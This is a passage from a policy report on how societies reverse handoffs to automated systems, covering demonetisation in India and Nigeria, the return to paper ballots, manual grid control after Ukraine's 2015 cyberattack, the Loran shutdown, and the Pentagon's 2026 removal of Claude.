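Cash became usable again well before the amount in circulation recovered. The central bank lifted the last limits on cash machines on 30 January 2017, and withdrawals soon returned to normal. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimate that the median district had regained its old level of currency by June, but their estimate adds up deliveries of new notes, and the national total is probably a better guide. On 16 February 2018 that total was 17.78 trillion rupees, just short of the earlier 17.97 trillion, according to Business Standard's *Cash still king as circulation at 99% of pre-demonetisation level*. By 31 March it had reached 101.8 per cent of its old level, according to the Reserve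 Bank of India's *Economic Review* (2018), so full recovery took about 16 months.

The amount of cash in India had been growing before the order, however. The Reserve Bank calculates that the March 2018 total was only about 88 per cent of what the earlier trend would have produced. The shortfall could reflect a lasting move to digital payment, though some of it may be savings that people had kept in notes and then left in the bank.

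India spent 128.77 billion rupees printing new notes over two years, according to Factly's *99.16% demonetized currency returned to the system*. That was nearly US$2 billion at the exchange rate of the time, though India would have spent some of it anyway to replace worn notes.

### Nigeria runs short of notes

Nigeria gave its people more warning than India did. On 26 October 2022 the governor of the central bank, Godwin Emefiele, announced new versions of the 200-, 500- and 1,000-naira notes. The new notes would be issued on 15 December, and the old ones would stop being legal tender on 31 January 2023. Ripples Nigeria reports that he wanted to make forgery harder and complained that the public was hoarding cash. He pointed out that over 80 per cent of the currency was outside bank vaults, though most banknotes would normally be. The bank also hoped to move people towards digital payment.

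Nigerians handed in their old notes and got too few new ones in return. Currency outside the banks fell from 2.57 trillion naira in December to 789 billion in January, a drop of 69 per cent in one month, according to Nairametrics' *Currency outside banks drop to N788.9 billion in January 2023* (2023). Some traders and cash agents refused old notes even before the deadline because they feared they wouldn't be able to exchange them in time, and this made the notes people still had less useful.

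Digital payments could not replace the missing cash. *Why Nigeria's Controversial Naira Redesign Policy Hasn't Met Its Objectives* (Monye, 2024) describes how people turned to bank apps and phone-code transfers, but the network failed under the load and many payments bounced. The eNaira, the central bank's digital currency, amounted to 0.09 per cent of the cash supply. In WeeTracker's *Cashless Turns Cash-Less* (2023), Gloria Anselem, who sells produce at a market in Port Harcourt, said that goods had spoiled because customers had no money to buy them, and that bank transfers were unreliable.

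The value of cashless transactions in Nigeria was 45 per cent higher in January 2023 than a year before, according to Agusto & Co.'s *Redesign gone wrong?*, but TechCabal's *Did the naira scarcity improve adoption of digital payments in Nigeria?* reports that electronic transactions fell for two months in a row. Both can be true, because payments peak every December and drop afterwards. The usual drop is still surprising at a time when millions of people had lost their main alternative, cash. Failed transfers are a likely reason.

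Informal businesses employ 93 per cent of Nigerian workers and make 90 per cent of their transactions in cash. Nigerian Breweries, which relied on cash for about 80 per cent of its retail sales, had its worst February in 15 years. One business research institute put the national loss from failed payments at 20 trillion naira, or about US$40 billion. That estimate is hard to reconcile with official growth, which slowed only from 3.5 to 2.3 per cent, although Nigeria's figures may miss informal trade much as India's do. Households that can use only cash are especially exposed. Wang, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) study a demonetisation alongside mobile money and trace these households' losses to farming, where cash and digital payment depend on each other.

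### The Supreme Court brings back the old notes

In March 2023 Nigeria's Supreme Court extended the validity of the old notes to the end of the year. The central bank abandoned its strict policy and began to reissue notes it had withdrawn, according to Nairametrics' *Currency outside circulation rises by N602 billion in March 2023* (2023). Currency outside the banks rose by 71 per cent that month. Total currency, including banks' holdings, rose from 982 billion naira in February to 2.4 trillion in April. In November the central bank declared the old notes valid indefinitely.

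India had cancelled its old notes permanently and had to wait for new ones to be printed. Nigeria could reissue its old notes because they still existed, and a court judgment was enough to make them legal tender again. An organisation replacing an older system might therefore keep the old equipment in storage for a year or two before scrapping it.

By November 2023, eight months after the ruling, Nigeria had 3.35 trillion naira in circulation, slightly more than before the redesign. This total overstates the recovery because prices had also risen. At March 2023's inflation rate of 22 per cent, 3.35 trillion naira would buy only about as much as 2.7 trillion had a year earlier.

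The notes were also not circulating as they had before. Techeconomy's *Currency Outside Banks Surges to 92% at N3.3tri in Q4 2023* (2024) reports that 92 per cent of them were outside the banks, compared with about 88 per cent before the redesign. In December cash machines ran empty again. Bloomberg's *Nigeria's Cash Crunch Returns on Anniversary of Failed Demonetization Campaign* (2023) attributed this to people hoarding cash because they remembered the first shortage. Nairametrics' *Currency in circulation exceeds pre-naira redesign level, hits N3.4 trillion in December* (2023) reports that the central bank gave the same explanation and insisted that there was enough cash. There may well have been, but the quantity of cash had recovered faster than people's confidence that they could get it, so they held on to notes that other customers then could not withdraw.

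### Why India's electronic wallets stayed

India's shortage also greatly increased the use of electronic wallets, phone apps that let customers pay shops from their bank accounts. Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti (2023), in *Shocks and Technology Adoption*, studied the country's largest wallet company, using weekly data on about a million businesses from May 2016 to June 2017. A shop needed only a phone and a bank account to join, and small shops paid no fees. In the first week after Modi's announcement, the number of transactions grew by more than 150 per cent. Growth slowed when cash became available again, but users did not leave.

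Their explanation is that a wallet is worth more to each shop when more people use it. In their model, a shop earns *M* if it relies on cash, and

*Mᵉ* + *C* × *X*

if it relies on the wallet. Here *Mᵉ* is what the wallet would earn if no other shop had it, *X* is the share of shops that do have it, and *C* is how much their presence adds. In one numerical illustration, *M* is normally 1, *Mᵉ* is 0.97 and *C* is 0.06. A wallet that nobody else uses is then slightly worse than cash, and one that everybody uses is slightly better. The two are equal when half the shops have joined.

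Suppose a shortage temporarily reduces the value of relying on cash to 0.6. Any shop that reconsiders will now choose the wallet. If 60 per cent of shops have joined by the time notes return, the wallet earns 1.006 and they have no reason to go back. If only 20 per cent have joined, it earns 0.982 and they drift back to cash. (In the full model, shops also try to anticipate what other shops will do, which moves the tipping point.)

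To test this, Crouzet and colleagues needed to separate the effect of the shortage from that of other changes in India, including the government's promotion of digital payment. Banks with a currency chest got new notes first, so districts where such banks held a small share of deposits were likely to run shorter of cash. Among districts with similar banking and population, wallet use rose more in those more exposed to the shortage. A district one standard deviation more exposed had about 55 per cent more growth in the amount paid by wallet, and about 20 per cent more growth in the number of businesses using it.

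New businesses also kept joining at a higher rate in these districts through the spring of 2017, after cash had returned. If shops had kept the wallet only because they had already installed it, the number of users would have stayed high, but others would have had no particular reason to keep signing up. Crouzet and colleagues estimate that adoption would have been 45 per cent lower without the benefit users bring one another.

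The company's data end only eight months after the order, but national figures show wallet payments still growing quickly until at least the end of 2019. *Digital Payments and Consumption* (Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) supports the same conclusion with a different comparison. Consumers who had relied more on cash before the order shifted more towards digital payment, and their spending remained higher once cash was available again.

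Nigeria offers weaker evidence because its digital payments were already growing quickly before the crisis. The Conversation's *Nigeria and digital banking* reports that instant bank transfers rose from 729 million in 2018 to 5.2 billion in 2022. At that pace, they would double about every 17 months without a crisis. WeeTracker's *From Chaos To Catalyst* cites data from Moniepoint, a payment company, suggesting that the crisis doubled the use of digital payments, but some of that increase may have happened anyway.

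In India, cash recovered while wallet use kept growing. In the model, a shop must choose between the two, but a real shop can put a wallet code on the counter and keep its till. The wallet also started from a very small base, so its use could grow several times over without displacing much cash. The hysteresis that makes it hard to bring cash back to a Swedish shop had little chance to develop in India, because few shops would have dismantled their arrangements for cash during a three-month shortage.

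A temporary handoff to an AI system could outlast its purpose in the same way. Suppose the hospitals in a region let an AI system arrange patient transfers during a strike by clerical staff. The system becomes more useful to each hospital as others join. When the clerks come back, any hospital could return to arranging transfers by telephone, but none would want to be the only one to switch back.

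### Does decay matter more than speed?

These cases suggest that the speed of a handoff may matter little, and that a society may be able to reverse even a very abrupt one if the supporting system is intact. India's system was intact. It had 3,975 currency chests in March 2018, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Currency Management*, about as many as Chodorow-Reich and colleagues counted in their data. Sweden lost its cash slowly, along with much of the cash chain, and is finding the loss harder to undo.

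The comparison can't support so strong a conclusion. Most Nigerians had no good alternative to cash, so they wanted it back immediately and shops were glad to take it. Swedes with working cards have no such need. Even if Sweden had kept every cash machine and carrier, most people would probably still pay by card, as Norwegians do despite their legal right to use cash. Sweden's low cash use may largely reflect a lack of demand, which tends to come with higher incomes and reliable digital payment, rather than the decay of its cash system.

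The shortages were also brief. A cash carrier can survive three or four bad months, and people don't forget how to handle cash in that time. If India had gone without large notes for ten years, its currency chests and carriers would have decayed too, no matter how suddenly the shortage began. The Indian government also never meant to abolish cash. It planned from the start to replace the notes, and the central bank controlled the supply, whereas Sweden has to persuade or compel private companies.

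Comparisons within India avoid some of these problems, because every district faced the same order in the same months. Crouzet and colleagues found that the wallet took hold more firmly in districts close to cities where many shops already used it. This suggests that the available alternatives affect whether a temporary change lasts. Their model suggests that duration also matters, because a shortage half as severe that faded half as fast would have left about 20 per cent more adoption in the long run. Neither result tests the decay of the cash chain, which hardly changed anywhere in India. Testing that would require a case where people still badly wanted cash but the carriers had gone.

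The speed of the withdrawals did affect how much damage they caused. Indians had less than four hours' notice and Nigerians about three months, and in both countries people lost work or stock before they could arrange another way to pay. A slower withdrawal would have given them more time to prepare. If the model is right, it would also have given the new system longer to establish itself and made a return to the old pattern of payment less likely.

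## Paper ballots, manual grid control and Loran navigation: cases outside payments

Cash is hard to bring back partly because shops, customers and cash carriers all have to return to it at about the same time. Other functions depend on fewer separate choices. An election authority can tell everyone to vote on paper, and an electricity company can send its own staff to operate a switch by hand. Comparing payments with voting, electricity and radio navigation therefore helps show which difficulties are specific to payments.

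### The Netherlands goes back to paper

Dutch voters mostly used voting machines for more than thirty years, according to *Committee to assess electronic voting* (2013), a notice from the Kiesraad, the country's Electoral Council. By the municipal elections of March 2006, 97.7 per cent of municipalities had them. The machines displayed the candidates, stored the votes and printed the totals when the polls closed. They couldn't recount the votes, only print the same result again. These details come from the Election Process Advisory Commission's *Voting with confidence* (2007), a review the Dutch government ordered after campaigners attacked the machines.

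The campaigners belonged to a foundation called We Do Not Trust Voting Computers. In October 2006 they published an examination of a machine made by the Dutch company Nedap, which they had managed to reprogram to play chess. They also found that it gave off radio signals that someone outside the polling station might pick up, which threatened the secrecy of the vote, as NDI's *The NGO Campaign on the Security of E-voting Machines in the Netherlands* describes. (NDI is the National Democratic Institute, an American organisation that supports elections abroad.)

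The commission reported on 27 September 2007 and preferred paper, because anyone can understand a paper vote and check the count. Four days later, in a case the foundation had started that March, a court in Alkmaar withdrew the approval of every Nedap machine, according to EDRi's *Electronic voting machines eliminated in the Netherlands* (2007). The other supplier's machines had already lost their approval. On 21 October the Netherlands also scrapped the regulation for approving new ones, and Nedap's appeals failed (NDI's *Netherlands*). The return to paper was complete, and its legal part took about a year from the campaigners' first report. The practical part could wait for the next election, since the country holds about one a year.

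Returning to paper was also cheap. The commission estimated that a ballot box would cost about €100, so 10,000 boxes, enough for the country's 9,000 polling stations and 1,000 spares, would cost €1 million. Voting booths and printed ballots would add a little. The design the commission preferred, in which a computer prints the voter's choice and a scanner counts the printouts, would have needed about €61 million of hardware, not counting software or shielding against radio signals. The ministry chose ordinary paper. The old equipment was probably the larger loss. A Nedap machine cost around €5,000, so one for every polling station would have cost €45 million new.

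Paper ballots did the whole job again, but more slowly. The commission's figures imply about 1,100 ballots per polling station. If one person takes 20 seconds (an invented figure) to unfold, sort and check each ballot, four people need about an hour and a half. The commission expected a scanner to take 15 to 30 minutes. On average, voters also spoil or leave blank 0.3 to 0.4 per cent of paper ballots.

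Municipalities bore most of the cost of going back to paper, which a few had reported needed far more staff. Some blind and partially sighted voters also lost the ability to vote without help, which machines with audio had given them in eleven municipalities in March 2006.

The Dutch return to paper ballots needn't be final. In 2013 the responsible minister was considering voting computers again for the 2017 parliamentary election, but voters still used paper in that election.

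### Germany, the United States and the advantages of elections

Germany had less to undo because most of the country still used paper in the 2005 federal election, when about two million people in five states voted on Nedap machines. Two voters challenged the result. The Federal Constitutional Court held in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009) that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge".

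Nobody could do that with a Nedap machine. It stored the votes only on an electronic module, and its software sat on two chips that carried the manufacturer's seals, under a screwed-down cover. The interior ministry had refused to publish the test reports, citing Nedap's trade secrets. The court didn't forbid voting machines as such, but its test requires a machine to leave something an ordinary voter can inspect. It refused to order a new election in the constituencies concerned. The 2005 election remains the last federal election in which voting machines were used, according to *Voting machines*, a page by the Bundeswahlleiterin, the official who runs federal elections.

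The United States has returned to paper ballots while still using machines. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute quoted by Election Law Blog, estimated that the share of votes with a paper record rose from 82 per cent in 2016 to 93 per cent in 2020. States and counties had replaced old paperless machines, often with federal money, and more people had voted by post. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026) now puts the figure at 96 per cent. About 69 per cent of voters mark a paper ballot by hand, and 27 per cent use a device that marks one for them. Scanners still do much of the counting, but officials can go back to the paper if they stop trusting the scanners.

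The last few per cent are switching to paper ballots slowly. Votebeat (2025), a news site that covers elections, reports that Louisiana is the only state not to use them statewide, and that a handful of mostly rural counties elsewhere can't afford new equipment. Louisiana has tried for years to replace its machines but has struggled with political infighting and complaints from bidders, according to PolitiFact.

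Returning to manual methods is in some ways easier for elections than for payments. Elections are rare, so a government can change the method between votes without interrupting anything, whereas a Swedish grocer has to keep selling food while the cash chain recovers. Someone who has never counted a ballot can probably learn in an evening. But a municipality still has to find many people to work one long day. German councils gave easier recruitment as one reason for buying voting machines, because volunteers could go home sooner.

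Above all, an election authority doesn't have to persuade users to switch back. Voters use whatever method their polling station offers and lose nothing if the next town uses a different one. Once the authority decides, everybody switches, so the hysteresis that keeps a Swedish shop cash-free hardly arises. Dutch law also still provided for paper ballots, and a few municipalities had never stopped using them, so the rules and some experienced staff were still available.

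### Ukraine's substations in December 2015

At 3:30 pm on 23 December 2015, power grid operators in western Ukraine saw the cursors on their screens start to move by themselves. Attackers had taken over the software used to monitor and control distant equipment, and were opening circuit breakers at more than 50 substations. About 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies lost power, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. CISA now attributes the attack to the Russian state.

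*Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2017) describes how the power companies responded. At one company, staff disabled the administrator account that the attackers were using, but the attackers continued with a second one. Another company cut off remote access in time to save only one substation. The operators eventually shut down their own control systems and switched to manual operation, which was the only way left to restore power.

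The attackers had also tried to prevent power from being restored. They wiped computers and flooded call centres with bogus calls so that customers couldn't report where the power was off. They also corrupted the built-in software of the converters that carry commands to the substations, so the control room couldn't have closed the breakers remotely even with a clean computer.

So crews drove to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. SANS, a cybersecurity training institute that investigated the attack, found that every customer had power again within three to six hours. The company serving the Kyiv region had reconnected its 80,000 customers by 18:56.

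Restoring power by hand after the cyberattack on Ukraine's grid required equipment that worked without software and people who knew how to use it. The substations still had their Soviet-era manual controls, E&E News reported. In *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, Lee and Conway, who helped investigate the attack, object to treating the six-hour recovery as a success for cyber defence. They credit the operators, who still knew how to run the system by hand and already did so when lightning struck or a part failed.

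### Months without automation

The companies restored supply in an afternoon, but getting their automation back took far longer. CISA's alert of late February 2016 described all three as still working under "constrained operations". Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) adds that they were then still running substations by hand and couldn't operate the breakers remotely. Lee and Conway say the loss of automation lasted almost a year. These accounts are compatible if the companies recovered remote control gradually.

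Part of the delay was a lack of trust. According to Sobczak and Behr (2016), in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*, the worst-hit companies spent months in manual mode because they couldn't be sure their networks were clean. The other part was hardware. The manufacturer couldn't repair the corrupted converters, so the companies needed new ones. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) advises other utilities to work out how many spares they would need for such devices and to rehearse cutting off remote access. (E-ISAC is the North American power industry's centre for sharing information about threats.)

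Running a grid manually for months could require a large staff. Keeping one person at each of 50 substations around the clock takes 8,400 hours of work a week (50 × 168), or 210 people working 40 hours each. A company that sends crews out only to operate breakers needs far fewer people, but its customers have to wait for a crew to arrive every time something trips.

The attack therefore affected customers for a few hours and the companies for months. In the terms used earlier, this was a temporary fallback, and a very good one, since it restored the whole supply. However, conditions were fairly favorable, because the day was unusually mild, the areas outside the city of Ivano-Frankivsk were mostly rural, and people were used to power cuts. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as a whole as low.

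A larger or more automated company might do worse. Marty Edwards, who then ran the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, told E&E News that manual control is easier when staff are in one small region than when they are scattered across several states. The attackers have also become faster, while the crews travel no faster than before. Lee and Conway report that in 2015 the attackers' work took 20 people about 45 minutes, and that software written for a second attack a year later could do it in 45 seconds.

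Some American experts concluded that the most important parts of the grid should keep simple controls and people to work them. One recalled a man called Fred who used to sleep at the substation and change settings when told to. Cris Thomas of the security firm Tenable called a return to manual operation "a step backward" if it took away from digital defences, and wanted better patches and safer code. He is right that manual controls don't keep attackers out. But operators can still use them after a control room has lost its screens, when better code no longer helps, or after an ordinary software fault.

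US utilities have since moved somewhat towards Fred. According to Kauffman's *The ‘MacGyver Project’*, the industry is drawing up plans to run the grid without its digital layer. These plans depend on keeping the physical handles in place, but keeping crews in practice may be harder. Ukrainian crews stayed competent because ordinary faults sent them out to substations. If an AI agent like the one in Xinchang dealt with most faults from the control room, crews would gradually forget how to use the handles, even if the handles were still there. Any rule that demands manual operation where AI is used faces the same difficulty.

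### Loran, a fallback that the United States took down

Loran-C was a network of ground-based radio transmitters that the US Coast Guard ran for navigation. A receiver compared the arrival times of pulses from several stations and calculated its position from the differences. Such a system can also broadcast accurate time, which phone networks, power grids and banks need to synchronize their equipment. Many of them get it from GPS, the American satellite navigation system. Loran's signals were much stronger than GPS signals, which are so weak when they reach the ground that they are easy to jam.

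By 2009 GPS had replaced Loran for most users. President Obama declared Loran-C obsolete that May, Congress allowed its closure in October, and the Coast Guard began to switch it off in February 2010, according to *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*, a US government history. Congress had debated upgrading the stations to a more accurate version, enhanced Loran or eLoran, as a national backup for GPS. President Bush had already ordered a backup in 2004, but his administration and Obama's both failed to deliver the eLoran system they had promised, according to the RNT Foundation, which campaigns for one.

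A House committee reopened the question in 2014. On 4 December 2018 President Trump signed a law that gave the Secretary of Transportation two years to set up a ground-based backup for GPS timing, as GPS World's *President signs National GPS Timing Resilience and Security Act* (2018) reported. But the U.S. Code's *Alternative timing system* makes this duty "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the department has to build the system only if Congress pays for it. The law included no money, but Congress did provide $10 million for a demonstration of the technology, according to the RNT Foundation's *National Timing Security and Resilience Act sent to President* (2018).

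According to the notes to the U.S. Code, Congress deleted the word "land-based" from the backup requirement in 2022, so a backup no longer has to be on the ground. In June 2026 an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) still described the system as "unimplemented". More than sixteen years after the shutdown began, the United States had no national replacement for Loran.

That is a long time, but it doesn't prove that the closure was irreversible. The United States could build transmitters without any technical obstacle. The obstacle seems to be that GPS keeps working. Whoever pays for a backup would bear the cost immediately, while the losses from a GPS failure would fall on phone companies, banks, utilities and their customers at some unknown date. Congress can quite easily pass a law about such a risk and postpone the funding.

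There is also a reasonable case against simply rebuilding Loran. The stations the Coast Guard switched off would have needed an upgrade to serve as a modern backup. A U.S. Department of Transportation report to Congress (2021) refers to an analysis meant to find the "best mix" of technologies, which might include several systems. That is a good reason to spend a year or two choosing, but it doesn't justify going without any backup in the meantime.

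### Britain builds a successor

Britain has put more money into the problem. The UK government announced £155 million, including £71 million to begin work on a national eLoran network and £68 million for the National Timing Centre, which will distribute time from its own clocks. Inside GNSS's *UK Invests £180 Million in National Timing Centre to Back Up GNSS* (March 2026) reported a £180 million programme for the centre. The plan combines satellites, ground-based radio and optical fibre, so that an attack on one is unlikely to stop the other two. France is joining the eLoran project, and much of northern Europe will be able to use the British time signal for free.

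Of the new ground-based parts, the timing centre is further along, with a contract award notice in July 2026 (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *National Timing Centre (NTC) Delivery Programme 2* (2026)). The eLoran network is still mostly a plan. In a May 2025 notice, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology (2025) expected the contract to build and run it to start at the end of April 2027. GovConExec, a trade publication, reports targets of initial operation by 2028 and full operation by 2030. That leaves at most 20 months from the start of the contract to a first working service, which is tight for a national radio network.

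Britain also has to restore the supply of eLoran receivers. Companies have little reason to make them when there is no signal, and a signal is useless without receivers. Cash machines and shops depend on each other in the same way. The government is paying for both the eLoran signal and the receivers. In January 2026 it set out to buy £200,000 worth of prototype timing receivers from Chronos Technology, the only company it had found that was developing a suitable one (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *eLoran Timing Receivers*, 2026). The Ministry of Defence's *UK armed forces better protected with new jamming proof navigation tech* describes a separate £6 million contract for a version that troops can take with them.

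### In use, idle or dismantled

The three older methods were in different states when people needed them. Ukrainian crews switched equipment by hand as part of their ordinary work. Dutch law still allowed paper voting, but nearly every municipality had gone years without using it, and the United States had taken down Loran.

| | Manual switching in Ukraine (in regular use) | Paper ballots in the Netherlands (mostly idle) | Loran in the United States (dismantled) |
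|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reverse | Three to six hours | About a year, most of it legal and political | Not achieved after 16 years |
| Cost | New converters and computers, and months of extra labour | About €1 million for ballot boxes, plus booths, printing and more staff | Unknown; Britain is spending £71 million to begin a comparable network |
| Share of capacity recovered | All of the supply, without remote control for up to a year | All, with a slower count | None |
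| Who bears the loss | Customers for hours, then the companies | Municipalities and blind voters | Anyone who relies on GPS time, if it fails |

The order in the table is as expected, but the functions differ too much to prove that the state of the fallback explains it. Voting would be easy to restore with a fallback in almost any condition. The Dutch fallback consisted largely of a box, a pencil and a paragraph of law, which keep well when idle. If Ukraine's manual controls had sat idle for thirty years, they might still have worked, but few people at the companies would have known which ones to operate first.

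Regular use of manual control also has limits. Storms and broken parts had prepared Ukrainian crews to work manually for a few hours, but they then had to work without remote control for most of a year. That required spare equipment in quantities the companies had little reason to stock for ordinary faults.

Apart from the cost, replacing a dismantled fallback is difficult because it needs a decision, a budget and a supplier at a time when the main system is working and the money has other uses. An existing fallback tends to survive until somebody decides to close it. If the Coast Guard had kept its stations running, the inertia in Congress that has held up the replacement might have protected them.

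Giving a fallback a small part of the normal job may be a cheap way to keep it from going idle, as in some American election audits. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, 49 states conduct post-election audits. Where the audit compares a sample of paper ballots with the machine's totals, officials get some practice for a full hand count.

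## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

In March 2026, the US Department of Defense ordered its staff and contractors to stop using Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic. This began the first large removal of an AI system from government work. Dutch election officials and Ukrainian engineers had to do without conventional machines and software instead. The department was in a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms and had no complaint about Claude's performance, so the case is a fairly direct test of how hard it is to remove an AI system from an organisation that relies on it.

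### From a contract dispute to a removal order

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, but always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. This account comes from the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

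Both limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't technically enforce them or see how the department used the model. The department still worried about its supplier. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that an Anthropic executive had once questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. He wrote that this made him doubt whether the company would keep its software working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeal ruling. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

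On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might expose it to spying or sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threat to compel supply suggests that the department valued Claude highly.

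Anthropic refused, and Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. He had already set a six-month period for handing the work to another provider, Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, a deadline of 2 September. Anthropic had to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help with the removal if the department preferred another vendor.

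### What the military used Claude for

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to get a model onto the Pentagon's classified networks. Until shortly before the dispute, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running there, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told the magazine that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent. She said it ran on top of existing software, where it summarised information, and had no connection to weapons. Because people still had to act on what it produced, Claude was probably easier to remove than the dispatch agent in Xinchang would be.

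Pentagon staff had built a good deal around Claude, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which provides intelligence analysis and helps with weapons targeting, contained many prompts (written instructions to the model) and workflows (series of automated tasks) built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Staff also used Claude Code widely to write their own software, and had created agents to sift through large amounts of data. Reuters reported that the military used Claude in the conflict with Iran and kept using it after the designation.

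This work depended on Claude to different degrees. A program that a developer wrote with Claude Code should keep running without Claude, though it may take longer to change, but a workflow that sends every document to Claude for a summary stops at once. The department ordered its contractors to assess and report how far they relied on Anthropic's products. Like New York's utility regulator, it apparently had no full list of its own, although it had already set the deadline.

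### Four layers of removal

Replacing a model like Claude involves at least four tasks. Early estimates of how long they would take ranged from minutes to a year and a half.

| Layer | What has to happen | Estimate in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Technicians install a rival model in Claude's place | Minutes |
| Certification | Security officials approve the changed system for a classified network | Months, or 12 to 18 months where a new system replaces an old one |
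| Workflows | Developers rebuild the prompts, automated tasks and agents they made for Claude | No figure |
| People | Users learn where the new model goes wrong | No figure, but "much longer" than changing the model |

The first estimate is plausible, but it covers only the installation. A source close to Palantir, which ran the platform that hosted Claude, told Scientific American that it was simple to remove one model and install another. However, a classified office can't use the new model until someone approves the result.

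The longest estimate for certification, 18 months, came from Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security. Counted from March 2026, that would have ended in September 2027, a year after the deadline. Another contractor told Reuters that recertification could take months. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months at the Pentagon.

Workflows need rebuilding because a new model may format its answers differently. For example, an analyst's prompt might ask Claude to list every vehicle mentioned in a report, and a second program might count the lines. If the new model produces the same list but puts an introductory sentence above it, every count will be one too high. Correcting the prompt takes five minutes, but somebody has to notice the error first, and a large system may have hundreds of such prompts. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven,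 according to one of Reuters' sources.

The fourth layer is users' knowledge of the model, and it is the hardest to measure. After months of use, people know which requests a model handles badly and which answers they need to check. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to leave too much to a machine, expected the risk to rise slightly during the changeover because people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. Those most at risk had built the most elaborate workflows and knew Claude best.

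The total time depends on how far these jobs can overlap. Suppose that certification takes six months, rebuilding four and retraining two. An office that does them one after another needs a year. If its developers rebuild and its staff train while officials review the new model, it needs only six months, but it must have another system to use in the meantime. The Pentagon had Claude, because Anthropic was still supplying it. An organisation whose supplier went bankrupt overnight would have to do the same work without its old model.

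### Spreadsheets and slow compliance

People temporarily took back some of Claude's work to fill the gap left by its removal. One official told Reuters that staff were now doing some tasks by hand, such as searching large datasets, with tools like Microsoft Excel, and described the whole change as wasteful. Claude had been on classified networks for only about a year and a half, so many of these staff would have done the same work without it quite recently.

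A Pentagon technologist said some other staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the six months were up. Contractors wondered whether to move quickly to a rival or to remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back.

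Such delay can be sensible for a single team. Suppose a team needs 100 working days to move to another model and sees a 40 per cent chance of a settlement that would make the move unnecessary. If it waits to see whether there is a settlement, it can expect to spend 60 days on the move on average instead of 100, though with a greater risk of finishing late. But when many teams reason this way, the department as a whole is likely to miss its deadline.

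On 20 March, a Marine Corps colonel said the corps would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). But that week the department's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in the Iran operations (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). In early June, the department was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI across its classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026).

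### When the removal ended

The department missed its deadline by about a month. On 10 September, eight days after the 180 days had run out, Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work had moved off Claude and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the work in Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The 90 per cent refers to the classified AI workload, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026).

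On 5 October the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. But the BBC's sources, who included former military personnel and contractors, said that Claude was still being actively used to analyse data the week before. This account comes from hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026) ("Anthropic is blacklisted but still at its post"), a Russian-language summary of the BBC's report.

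These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Michael's figure of 90 per cent came 188 days after the removal order. At the same average pace, removing the remaining 10 per cent would have taken another three weeks, until about 1 October. His figure is therefore consistent with Claude still being in use somewhere in the last days of September.

The early October date for the end of use is fairly secure, but it is unclear when Maven, the best-known system in which the military used Claude to analyse data, stopped using it. Michael said that all of Maven had moved months earlier. If the BBC's sources were talking about Maven, either he was wrong or some users kept access after the official changeover. Michael was responsible for the policy and had reason to present it as a success, while contractors who disliked losing Claude had reason to stress how long it lasted.

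The reason for the delay is also unclear. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean account of the BBC's report, attributes it to the number of systems that contained Claude, but *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) says nobody has explained it. The number of systems and the slow compliance that Reuters found in the spring are both plausible causes.

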